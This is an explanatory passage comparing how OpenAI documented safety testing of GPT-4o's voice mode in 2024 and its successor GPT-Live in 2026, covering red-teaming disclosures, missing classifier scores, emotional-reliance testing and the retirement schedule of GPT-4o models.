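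Defending itself, OpenAI told the Post through a spokesperson that it had held back some multimedia features "initially to continue our safety work". Those features almost certainly included the voice, so the statement is direct evidence that safety was a reason for leaving it out of the May launch. It doesn't explain why OpenAI needed another month in June.

### How OpenAI documented later voice models

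OpenAI's fullest later account of voice testing appears to be the system card for GPT-Live, the successor to Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI published it on 8 July 2026, the day it released the models, so customers did not have to wait for it as they had in 2024. It contains more than the GPT-4o card about how the model responds to real users, but much less about who tested it:

| What OpenAI reported | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-Live, 2026 |
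|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | More than 100 | Some, but no number |
| Their languages | 45 | Several, but no number |
| Their countries | 29 | Not given |
| Stages of testing | Four, with the number of testers in each | Three, without numbers |
| Testing before any safety training | Not stated | Yes, in the first round |
| Accuracy of a voice classifier | Precision and recall | Not given |
| Safety scores based on users' recordings | None | Yes |
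| Study of persuasion by voice | More than 3,800 participants | None |

It is slightly unclear how large a part outsiders played. The card mentions both internal and external red teamers, but OpenAI's announcement of the models that day mentioned only "internal experts". The announcement is a summary and may have left the outsiders out. The GPT-4o card was clear enough to avoid this confusion.

OpenAI may have had less reason to commission a large search in 2026, because it had two years of experience with a similar product and knew much better which problems to look for. Testing the models without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards also improved the method. But neither point explains why OpenAI didn't include a sentence giving basic facts such as the number of testers.

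The missing classifier scores matter more, because in 2024 readers could at least see how the classifier had performed in OpenAI's test, and they have no such measure for GPT-Live's safeguards against imitation. OpenAI says its monitoring allows it to measure how common unsafe behaviour is among actual users. The card does not include those rates, and they can't be worked out from its test scores.

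The persuasion study has no equivalent because OpenAI's priorities changed. For GPT-Live, OpenAI lists biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as Preparedness categories, but not persuasion.

During early tests of GPT-4o, including the red teaming, OpenAI noticed people using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company considered these cases harmless but thought they needed more study. The New York Times reported that outside testers thanked the chatbot more often when they used the voice mode, and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The newspaper also reported that the voice mode inspired OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects its users' emotional well-being. OpenAI's researchers worked with a team at MIT, and that autumn they analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users.

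By 2026, emotional reliance had become a regular part of OpenAI's safety tests. On OpenAI's test of difficult user recordings, the larger GPT-Live model scored 0.82, and the version of Advanced Voice Mode it replaced scored 0.88. The difference was not statistically significant, and the model showed no measurable improvement on a problem OpenAI had noticed in its testers two years earlier. OpenAI said it would also monitor emotional reliance over the longer term, which makes sense because attachment may take months to develop.

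OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced in September that developers could use the larger GPT-Live model in their own products and customise how it speaks and acts. GPT-Live passes difficult questions to a second model, and the July tests measured the combination that ChatGPT used. Developers who pair GPT-Live with different models or tools can't assume the same results.

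### What is still available

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's list of models on 13 February 2026, though business and education customers could still use it in customised chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI had also removed the model when it released GPT-5, but restored it after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred it (OpenAI, 2026).

Voice mode continued after the removal. OpenAI explains in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that voice uses a similar base model to GPT-4o but is "ultimately a different model" from the text version the company was retiring.

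Advanced Voice Mode is no longer the default, but in autumn 2026 OpenAI still offered it in ChatGPT's settings under the name "Advanced". Subscribers need it to share video or their screen during a conversation, because GPT-Live does not support either. OpenAI has updated the feature since 2024, so the model behind it may differ from the one tested that year.

OpenAI also offers a "Standard" option that works like the original chain and restores some of the privacy users lost with the change to GPT-4o. OpenAI deletes Standard recordings after transcribing them, unless the user has agreed to share them for training. It normally keeps recordings from the other two options for 30 days.

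Developers can still use the text version of GPT-4o through the API, but OpenAI's page of planned retirements lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the August and November 2024 versions. The audio models, listed as "gpt-4o-audio" and "gpt-4o-realtime", are due to shut down on 20 January.

The audio entry may be misleading. In *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a developer points out that nobody can use that name to call a model, because the real names all contain "preview". In May 2026, OpenAI retired the audio version that Stewart and colleagues had used to estimate children's ages. Researchers may therefore no longer be able to repeat the published experiments on GPT-4o's voice.
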